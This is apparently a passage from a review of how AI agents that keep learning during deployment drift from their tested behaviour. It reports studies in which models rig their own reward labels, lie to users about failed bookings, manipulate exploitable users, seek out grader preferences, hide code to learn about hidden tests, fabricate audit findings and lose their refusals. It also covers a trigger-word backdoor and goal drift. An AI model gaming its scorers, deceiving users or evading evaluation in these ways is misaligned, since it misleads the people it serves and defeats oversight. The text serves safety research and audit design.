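Most experiments stop after a few rounds of updates. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small language models for up to a year of simulated working days, with each model attempting 30 tasks a day. Each night, training updated an add-on using recent lessons and the attempts that a judge had accepted. The 127 runs compared different judges, and most runs used an online shopping test with simulated customers.

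Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. A separate program that judged the work from customers' reactions did no better when it mistook politeness for approval, because customers often thanked the model for trying and then went elsewhere. Three of five runs collapsed after training on the first night on such failures as if they were successes. An improved version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five runs performing close to models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, performance had fallen to the level of self-judging, although the labels were still accurate. Kongsilp attributes this to having too few labeled examples.

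Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the lessons predicted the final result well (a rank correlation of −0.81). Reading customers' reactions correctly didn't help when customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the job. In a customer-service test with this limitation, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures for which a customer had thanked the agent.

The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may decline less. But the decline came late, so a company that tested nightly retraining for only two weeks could have approved the version that was performing worse by day 60.

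### How deployed systems change from use

Some of the best industrial evidence comes from the engineering company Bosch. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a later study with the same main title, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) applied their method of rebuilding old examples to predictive maintenance, which aims to catch faults before a machine fails. They found large gains on data from a high-volume precision-machining process and then on streaming data from Bosch machines. Factories are a sensible place to try the method because the volume of data and the rules on keeping it often rule out ordinary replay. The study supports only the retention part of the learning loop, because engineers chose the tasks and supplied the data. The model did not have to detect gaps in what it had learned or request information to fill them.

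Another Bosch system learns through text. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a maintenance chatbot that has run on an active production line for eight months. By April 2026 it had given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. The true rate could be higher, since nobody checked the answers users didn't flag. When workers ask about a fault that matches no past record, the dashboard shows the gap, and staff can correct the stored knowledge or add a checked answer from a recent incident.

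General-purpose agents work in a similar way, except that they can write some of the text themselves. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) distinguishes the model from the harness, the surrounding software that manages its memory, skills and tools. Coding agents such as Claude Code read a project's instruction file when they start and load skill files as needed. An agent can edit those files at the end of a job, and the next session will follow the new version without any change to the model.

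Cursor, which makes a code editor, goes further and retrains its Composer model on how people react to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data stays close to what the current model does, which makes the training more stable.

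Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. With the retrained model, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and the company measured them on its own product, but they come from real work, unlike most results in continual learning research.

Cursor's engineers, not Composer, decide which user behaviour counts as success, and their system starts each round of training. Composer learns from all users' pooled behaviour, so a company can't teach it in-house naming rules this way and has to write them in an instruction file. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of the model tailored to particular organisations.

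## When the learner can influence its teachers

Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions, which Composer's behaviour partly causes. The same loop exists wherever an agent's score depends on the labels it collects and the agent controls how it collects them. Such an agent can raise its score by doing better work or by getting more favourable answers for the same work.

Suppose the invented company gives its office agent one point for every invoice that a manager approves on first review. The agent files 100 invoices a day and puts 80 in the right category. A strict manager would approve only those 80, while a lenient manager would approve all 100. If the agent can choose whom to ask, it earns 20 more points a day by always asking the lenient manager than it would with the strict one, though its filing is no more accurate. If it also retrains on the approvals, 20 wrong categories a day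 enter its training data labeled as correct.

Choosing the manager is the crudest way of influencing the label. The agent could also ask late on a Friday, leave out the line of the invoice that would raise doubts, or suggest a category so firmly that a busy person agrees. The Instagram agent had a mild incentive to influence the people it asked, because it was rewarded partly for getting answers.

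The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait through a population, to the traits of a model in training. In its simplest form the equation is

change in a habit's share = covariance of the habit with reward / average reward

Suppose the office agent starts by asking each manager half the time, and each round of training strengthens a habit in proportion to the approvals it brings. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (100 − 80) = 5 and the average reward is 90, so the lenient manager's share of the questions rises by 5/90, from 50% to 55.6%. After ten rounds it is about 90%. In the paper's simulation, a trait spread because it was correlated with reward, even though the reward function did not include it. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it, which is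 a reason to limit the agent's choices before training starts.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function, the rule that scores everything they might do, while already trying to score well. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the choice of which parent to ask decides which career the child should pursue. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child would score 10 if the goal were to become a banker and only 1 if it were to become a doctor.

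A learning process is **riggable** if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. It is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average is the same for every policy (every way of behaving):

E[R | policy 1] = E[R | policy 2]

**Uninfluenceable** is a stricter condition. Here the facts of the world fix the right reward function, and the agent's actions only help it find out which world it is in:

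P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

The sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's actions affect only the last term, its evidence about the world.

The child's situation can fall into any of three types, depending on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing a parent | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | None | Uninfluenceable |
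| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Changes the answer when they disagree, but not the average | Unriggable, influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks the answer | Riggable |

The office agent with two managers belongs in the last row, because it picks the standard for its work by picking the manager.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still have very bad results. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour is decided by a coin toss and which is normally rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each colour is still the rewarded one half the time, so the average is unchanged and the process is still unriggable, but the program can now earn its reward by losing on purpose.

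An office could have the same problem with a roster. Suppose half the days bring awkward invoices, and nobody knows in advance which days. The roster assigns the strict manager to whichever days turn out to be awkward and another manager to the rest. An agent could edit the roster beforehand to give the strict manager the routine days instead. Each manager would still check the agent's work half the time, so a count of each manager's checks would look fair.

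### Refusing to ask

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a small grid. The agent starts one step from some money, which gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and one step from a stethoscope, which gives a reward of 1 if medicine is. The father is nearby, the mother is further away, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asks a parent. The researchers compared it with a "counterfactual" agent, for which the right career is whatever the mother would say if asked.

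| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear "banker", then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

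In the first row, the agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because the answer counts only after somebody has given it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of every riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy does worse than some other policy on every reward function.

The middle row matters most for a workplace. The agent knows that either parent would say "doctor" and that hearing it would lower its expected score, so it asks neither. An office agent that expected the strict manager to reject a category would have the same reason not to ask. To the company, the agent would appear to have missed a gap, but better gap detection wouldn't help.

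The researchers took the mother's answer as correct for both agents but built only the counterfactual agent to follow it, so that agent's good scores are less meaningful than they seem. The experiment clearly demonstrates how the ordinary agent fails, but it is weak evidence that the counterfactual agent would work outside a grid.

### What it costs to rule out influence

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that was written in the envelope an hour ago can't change that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. The counterfactual method sets the goal to whatever the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, so the agent can't change the goal by writing in the envelope.

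For the invented office agent, the correct category could be the one the clerk would have chosen without hearing from the agent. But nobody observes that choice, so the agent has to estimate it, and it may know too little about the clerk to do so.

People also have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for self-initiated learning, which is meant for situations nobody prepared for. The invented company will hire new managers and change its accounting rules, but the agent might influence any method people use to update its idea of a correct filing.

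The terms also need exact definitions. For example, the rule "ask the clerk" needs to specify whether an automatic out-of-office reply counts as an answer. Armstrong and colleagues do not cover how to tie words like "asking" and "parent" to real things in their paper.

### Why an uncertain agent might choose the strict manager

Research on assistance games suggests that a well-designed agent would seek honest answers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues formalized the idea in 2016. In these games, a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore treats what the person says and does as evidence about the reward.

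Suppose the office agent is rewarded for correct filing, and approvals are only evidence of it. Before the agent asks, each invoice has an 80% chance of being filed correctly. The lenient manager approves everything, so an approval leaves that chance at 80%. The strict manager's reply raises it to 100% or lowers it to zero. This agent would ask the strict manager, and it would avoid leading questions because they make the answers less informative.

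It would also have a reason to accept correction, as the same group argued in 2017 in *The Off-Switch Game*. Say the agent has written a new filing rule that has a 70% chance of saving $40 and a 30% chance of costing $60. The clerk can block the rule, always judges correctly, and costs $3 to ask:

- use the rule without asking: 0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $60 = $10
- drop the rule: $0
- let the clerk decide: 0.7 × $40 − $3 = $25

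Letting the clerk decide is worth the most because the clerk stops the rule exactly when it would do harm. Hiding the rule from the clerk would cost the agent $15.

The argument fails if the agent is too sure of itself. If it gives the rule a 99% chance of being good, using the rule straight away is worth $39 and asking first is worth $36.60, so a rational agent would not ask, even if its confidence were misplaced. This is a serious weakness because current models are often overconfident.

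Whether asking helps also depends on how good the clerk's judgement is. If the agent again starts at 70%, asking beats acting alone only when the clerk judges more than about 67% of rules correctly. An agent that wrongly rated the clerk below that would ignore a good adviser. If it mistook the lenient manager for a careful one, it would trust every approval. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that if a programmer makes a mistake in the set of rewards the agent considers possible, the agent can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command.

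A further assumption is that people's preferences stay the same while the agent learns them. If a year of the agent's convenient suggestions leads the clerk to stop caring whether carbon credits have their own category, the agent will have changed the clerk's honest answer.

Finally, the argument doesn't apply to an agent whose reward is approval. That agent may be very uncertain about what people want and still have no reason to find out, because it only has to predict what they will approve of. Systems trained on thumbs-up ratings are much closer to this design than to an assistance game.

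### Models trained to please users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of such training. The researchers started with small language models that had already been through safety training, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones with the updated version.

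In one setting, users asked a model for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

Williams and colleagues then tested therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible, which made these users easier to identify, but the researchers report the same result without that hint.

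Two attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

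The users were simulated, the models are now old, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so we can't infer from the study how common such behaviour is with real users. The study does show that a few exploitable people are enough to produce it. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, which makes individual annotators harder to exploit. An office agent, by contrast, has its colleagues' names and may keep a record of how each of them answers.

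### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

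The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the case is weaker evidence about cause than the simulations, but much better evidence about what happens to checks in practice.

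The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive signals from users. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, so the trial gave very little evidence about whether the approval was deserved.

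### Learning what the grader wants

An agent could also learn a general habit of working out who scores it and what that scorer rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to measure because a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

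The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then got a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If they behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader were guiding them more than their beliefs about the leadership.

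They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Documents about honesty may have made both copies more honest in general, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone. Tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, also supported the finding. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models became more inclined to side with the grader during training, while their preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little.

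In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that something about the particular training matters.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the scorer rewards helps with every task, while a trick for one task helps only with that task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

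If more varied training does encourage reward-seeking, having many people score an agent could backfire. A company might have fifty people score its office agent so that it can't adapt to one manager's quirks. The agent would then gain much more from learning to identify whoever is scoring it than from learning any one person's quirks.

### Taking the score out of the agent's reach

The invented company could change who answers, who keeps the score or what the score counts. The table shows the agent's expected points per day under four rules, assuming the strict manager also says where the 20 returned invoices belong and the agent corrects them.

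| Rule | Agent prefers the lenient manager | Agent prefers the strict manager |
|---|---|---|
| One point per first-time approval | 100 | 80 |
| The same, but a coin decides who answers | 90 | 90 |
| An auditor counts the invoices that end up correct | 80 | 100 |
| One point per first-time approval, minus 30 per error found in a random 5% audit | 70 | 80 |

With the coin, the agent gains nothing by choosing a manager, but it can still word its questions to suit whoever answers. Hiding that person's identity from the agent would help, for the reason Williams and colleagues give about annotators. However, both measures prevent the agent from sending a question to the colleague most likely to know the answer. As a compromise, the agent could name the expertise it needs, such as tax or purchasing, and separate software could pick the person.

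Separating the score from the asking does more, because it makes the strict manager's corrections valuable to the agent. The agent then collects answers so that it can file correctly, much as it would in an assistance game. But an auditor still has to produce the score, and a reward-seeking agent would turn its attention to the auditor. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score it. The auditor's criteria and messages therefore have to be kept where the agent can't read or write them.

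The worst arrangement is for the agent to score itself. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward. The training didn't directly reward the model for giving high ratings, but one of the 60 runs ended with the model announcing that its draft had earned "a full Band 10/10". Zhong describes this as a toy project, but *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* built four kinds of loophole into training, including self-evaluation, and found that models often learned to exploit such flaws without being told to.

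Random audits deter an agent as fines do, by making the expected penalty larger than the gain. Each wrong approval earns the agent one point, so if the chance of an audit is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 20 points. The audits have to be random because an agent that could predict which invoices the auditor would check could behave well on those alone. Small samples can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. If an agent misleads 2% of its colleagues, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none with those colleagues.

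A company that uses a second AI system as the auditor has to be careful how it rewards that system. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded AI auditors for finding worrying behaviour in other models, and the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions they hadn't established. It helped to have a judge compare pairs of investigations instead of scoring each alone, and to include models with no worrying behaviour in the training.

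The remaining option is to reward the agent only for labels that people would have given without its influence. This is the counterfactual method again, which a company can approximate with an experiment. For a random sample of invoices, a colleague who hasn't seen the agent's question chooses a category from the invoice alone. Suppose colleagues accept 95% of the agent's suggestions, but only 80% of its suggestions match these blind choices. The 15-point gap is an estimate of how much the agent's questions change people's answers. Some of that change may be legitimate, since the agent might have pointed out a contract clause that the blind colleague missed. Somebody would therefore have to read a few of the mismatches before changing the agent's score.

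This approach conflicts with one natural response to the GPT-4o case, which is to reward a model for users' satisfaction months later. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rewarding later satisfaction might discourage empty flattery, but it would also reward the model for changing what satisfies users. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve. For the office agent, a later audit of the invoices is a safer long-term measure than a later survey of the clerk.

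## How behaviour drifts after approval, and how to detect it

A safety test describes only the version of an agent tested, so the result goes out of date if the agent keeps learning. For example, last quarter's audit of the invented office agent describes only the filing rules it followed that quarter. Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour away from what its testers saw. It is easy to overlook because the agent may be getting better at its job at the same time.

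*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Barez describes three ways the test results could stop being true within six months.

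CodeBot's behaviour could drift in three ways even without an attacker. It could pick up dangerous knowledge from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. Its refusals could also weaken. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to give in when people object, including to the five who don't have a legitimate purpose. Finally, it could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers tend to ask and be more careful with those than with ordinary requests.

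CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez thinks frontier models that learn this way are still some time away. Cursor's Composer already does some of this, though Cursor tests each version before releasing it.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

The best evidence for the second route comes from fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless examples can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with newer models. Both papers used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with. The GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 results are from the 2023 paper.

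| Model | Training on Alpaca | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Whole collection, once | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Whole collection, once | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 100 examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 100 examples, LoRA add-on | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 5,000 examples, LoRA add-on | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 100 examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% |

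The 75.4% figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The 2023 experiments found that larger training steps and smaller batches did more damage, and Guo and colleagues used both. Their Llama model also became less capable in general, falling from 69% to 55% on a broad knowledge test. But the LoRA results are a warning for anyone who plans to retrain an agent a little every night, because LoRA looked safe after 100 examples but not after 5,000.

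A company that measured only how well the model did its job could miss the change. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small clinical assistant trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, while the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. In the invented office, an agent retrained on carbon invoices might file them perfectly but become more willing to change a supplier's bank details in response to an emailed request.

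Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer can even depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained on school mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that results also become less consistent after fine-tuning. Its experiments repeated each training run with five random seeds and tested every resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. So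 nobody can predict the next version's safety from the training data alone.

### Drift without retraining

People can delete a harmful note once they find it, but notes can change an agent's behaviour a great deal before then. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where they tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows.

In the main memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and writing down strategies that worked. Its weights stayed the same. With these strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced the code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harmful code.

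In a second experiment, a customer-service agent handled 100 simulated conversations and answered ten test questions after every tenth one. Its behaviour was stable until the test at conversation 60, when it abruptly got worse. Shortly before that test, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the change, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs. A monthly test could easily fall just before a change like this and miss it.

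Changes to weights affected behaviour more gradually. Shao and colleagues retrained two models with the Absolute Zero self-play method and measured their safety every ten steps. Safety declined steadily over 200 steps, though the practice tasks contained nothing harmful.

In one workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds improving how an agent tackled coding problems. The winning design generated three answers and picked the best, and a person who read it would probably have approved it. But refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick detailed programs, and the most detailed program was sometimes the most harmful.

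The results on tools are weaker evidence of drift. Agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of these cases were unsafe. The paper's introduction gives the figure as over 76%, but only the worst of the eight models reached 76%. Shao and colleagues didn't compare these agents with new ones that had no tools to reuse, so the unsafe cases may reflect careless programming that was there from the start.

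The memory results might be due to length, since longer instructions can confuse a model whatever they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave web-browsing agents notes from harmless tasks only, then replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

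| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Same length, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the notes therefore mattered rather than their length. The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe. Some of the increase in unsafe behaviour, however, came from new competence. In up to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe in a household test, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its actions correctly, so it could carry out a harmful task it had previously failed at.

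Adding notes about past refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Experience can also weaken a useful habit. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a coding tool for hard mathematics, then showed it a growing record of easy problems it had solved more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. Similarly, after a month of simple stationery orders, the invented office agent could learn that checking the purchase order is a waste of time.

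### Experience that changes goals

These experiments measured changes in what agents do. A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong discusses whether continual learning could also change what they are trying to achieve. Its post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers choose training material carefully but have little control over what an agent encounters at work. The post compares this with human jobs, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours and people who negotiate for a living often get better at manipulating others. An agent that learns from its results would come under similar pressure.

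Reflection is a less obvious cause of drift. An agent working on a long project has to ask whether its intermediate goals are worth pursuing, and according to the post, it may eventually ask the same about its basic goals. It might do so because two goals conflict, for example when an honest answer would be unhelpful, or because its instructions don't cover the situation. It might then replace several values with one simpler principle. People do this when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, which judges acts only by their effect on total welfare. A learning agent can save such a conclusion, whereas a chatbot without memory loses it when the session ends.

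The obvious objection is that an agent can question its methods without questioning its purpose. A developer could also train an agent not to question its instructions. The post acknowledges that other researchers disagree with its account of what triggers this kind of change, and it cites no experiment in which an agent's basic goals changed this way. For now, the change is a reasoned possibility, supported by much less evidence than the erosion of refusals.

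If agents share a memory, one agent's conclusion can reach all the others. The post argues that goals of gaining influence are especially likely to spread this way, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. The copied cheats in Vaid's experiments are evidence that behaviour spreads, but not that goals do. Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game in which collusion was worthwhile only if enough of them joined in. Training against collusion reduced it at first, but when two or four colluders were enough, early successes in the shared history increased it again. When the game required six or eight, early failures discouraged it.

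Memory also makes agents harder to audit. An evaluator can invent many memories for a test, but it is hard to invent months of events in which each one led to the next.

The post also lists benefits. If the agent keeps its memories in plain language, a monitor can read what the agent has learned as well as what it does. A person can question an agent about its past work, and an honest agent gives more useful answers if it remembers that work. Developers could also correct a fault soon after it appears instead of waiting for the next release. The evidence on quick correction is mixed. After training on 100 harmless examples had raised harmful compliance, Guo and colleagues needed only ten examples of safe behaviour to bring it back to zero. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models extra safety training, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

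The risks are greatest when people cannot read an agent's updates and those updates can take it arbitrarily far from the tested version. A companion post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, therefore recommends work on training an assistant's character so firmly that even direct retraining would not easily override it.

### How many test prompts it takes

An evaluator can look for drift in several ways:

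| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | How often this version misbehaves on a set of prompts | Goes out of date with the next update |
| Test of whole learning histories | Where learning could take the agent | Covers few of the possible histories |
| Check of internal features | Whether the mechanism behind a behaviour still works | Requires access to the model and knowledge of what to look for |

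Behavioural tests are the most familiar, but small changes in rare behaviour take many prompts to detect. Suppose the approved version of the office agent carries out 1% of harmful requests, and the company wants to know if a later version carries out 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard approximation for the number of prompts per version is

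n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, 0.84 to the 80% chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here it gives 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 prompts for each version. Other changes need very different numbers:

| Rise in harmful compliance | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 97 |
| 1% to 3% | 765 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,315 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 7,830 |

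A test of 100 prompts would detect a collapse like the ones in the fine-tuning experiments, but even a test of 440 prompts would miss a rise from 1% to 3% about 43% of the time.

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed. In the best case, where every prompt that defeated the old version also defeats the new one, about 390 are enough. But each time the company reuses its prompts, the agent has another chance to learn them.

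Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the company tested an unchanged agent every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, assuming the tests are independent. The company could reduce that to about 5% by requiring stronger evidence each week, but it would then need about 1,670 prompts per test, or 87,000 a year.

Each new version should be compared with the approved version as well as the previous one, because small changes can accumulate. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a calculation in which each generation of an agent is 1% less safe than the one before. No single step looks alarming, but after 50 generations the agent has lost roughly 40% of its safe behaviour (0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61). Real drift may be faster, slower or more sudden.

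Barez warns that an agent which learns from everything it does may also learn from its tests, and get better at passing them without getting any safer. The company can largely prevent this by testing a copy of the agent with learning switched off, then deleting the copy. That doesn't help if the agent has already learned from ordinary work what a test looks like. In the 2023 fine-tuning paper, researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained three "magic words". It complied with 63.3% of requests that contained the words and 4.2% of those that didn't, so a test using only plain requests would have missed most of the harmful behaviour. Some of the office agent's test prompts should therefore look exactly like its normal invoices and emails.

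### Testing whole learning histories

Testing every update is impractical if an agent learns constantly and has a separate copy for each user. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing how an agent develops:

1. Evaluators run many copies of the agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and give each copy a different series of experiences. Evaluators can write these, simulate users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next.
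2. At intervals they pause each copy's learning and measure what it can do and what it tends to do.
3. They use the results to train a monitor that predicts, from an agent's present state and its next experiences, how its behaviour will change.
4. After release, the monitor warns when a real agent seems to be heading somewhere unsafe or has become hard to predict.

One copy of the office agent might work for a lenient manager, another through a month of urgent payments, and a third with suppliers who insert false rules into their invoices. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests also varying the order of events, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It points out that simulated users can show how the agent behaves but not how real people would be affected, so a test with a simulated clerk can't show whether a real clerk would stop checking.

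The method requires many prompts. If 3% of histories lead to unsafe behaviour, evaluators must test 99 histories for a 95% chance of including at least one of these. Testing each history at ten points, with 765 prompts per point, would take about 757,000 prompts.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compare learning agents with the weather, where tiny differences grow until long-range forecasts fail. The customer-service agent that changed after one refund suggests that the comparison is reasonable. An agent might also have several stable ways of behaving, and a sandbox could miss a harmful one if no test history led to it. Sandbox tests can therefore prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out, however many histories they cover. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider these open questions and recommend starting with agents already in use. Their proposal has not yet had a full trial, so it is best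 seen as a way to discover kinds of drift that the company should then test for.

### Looking inside the model

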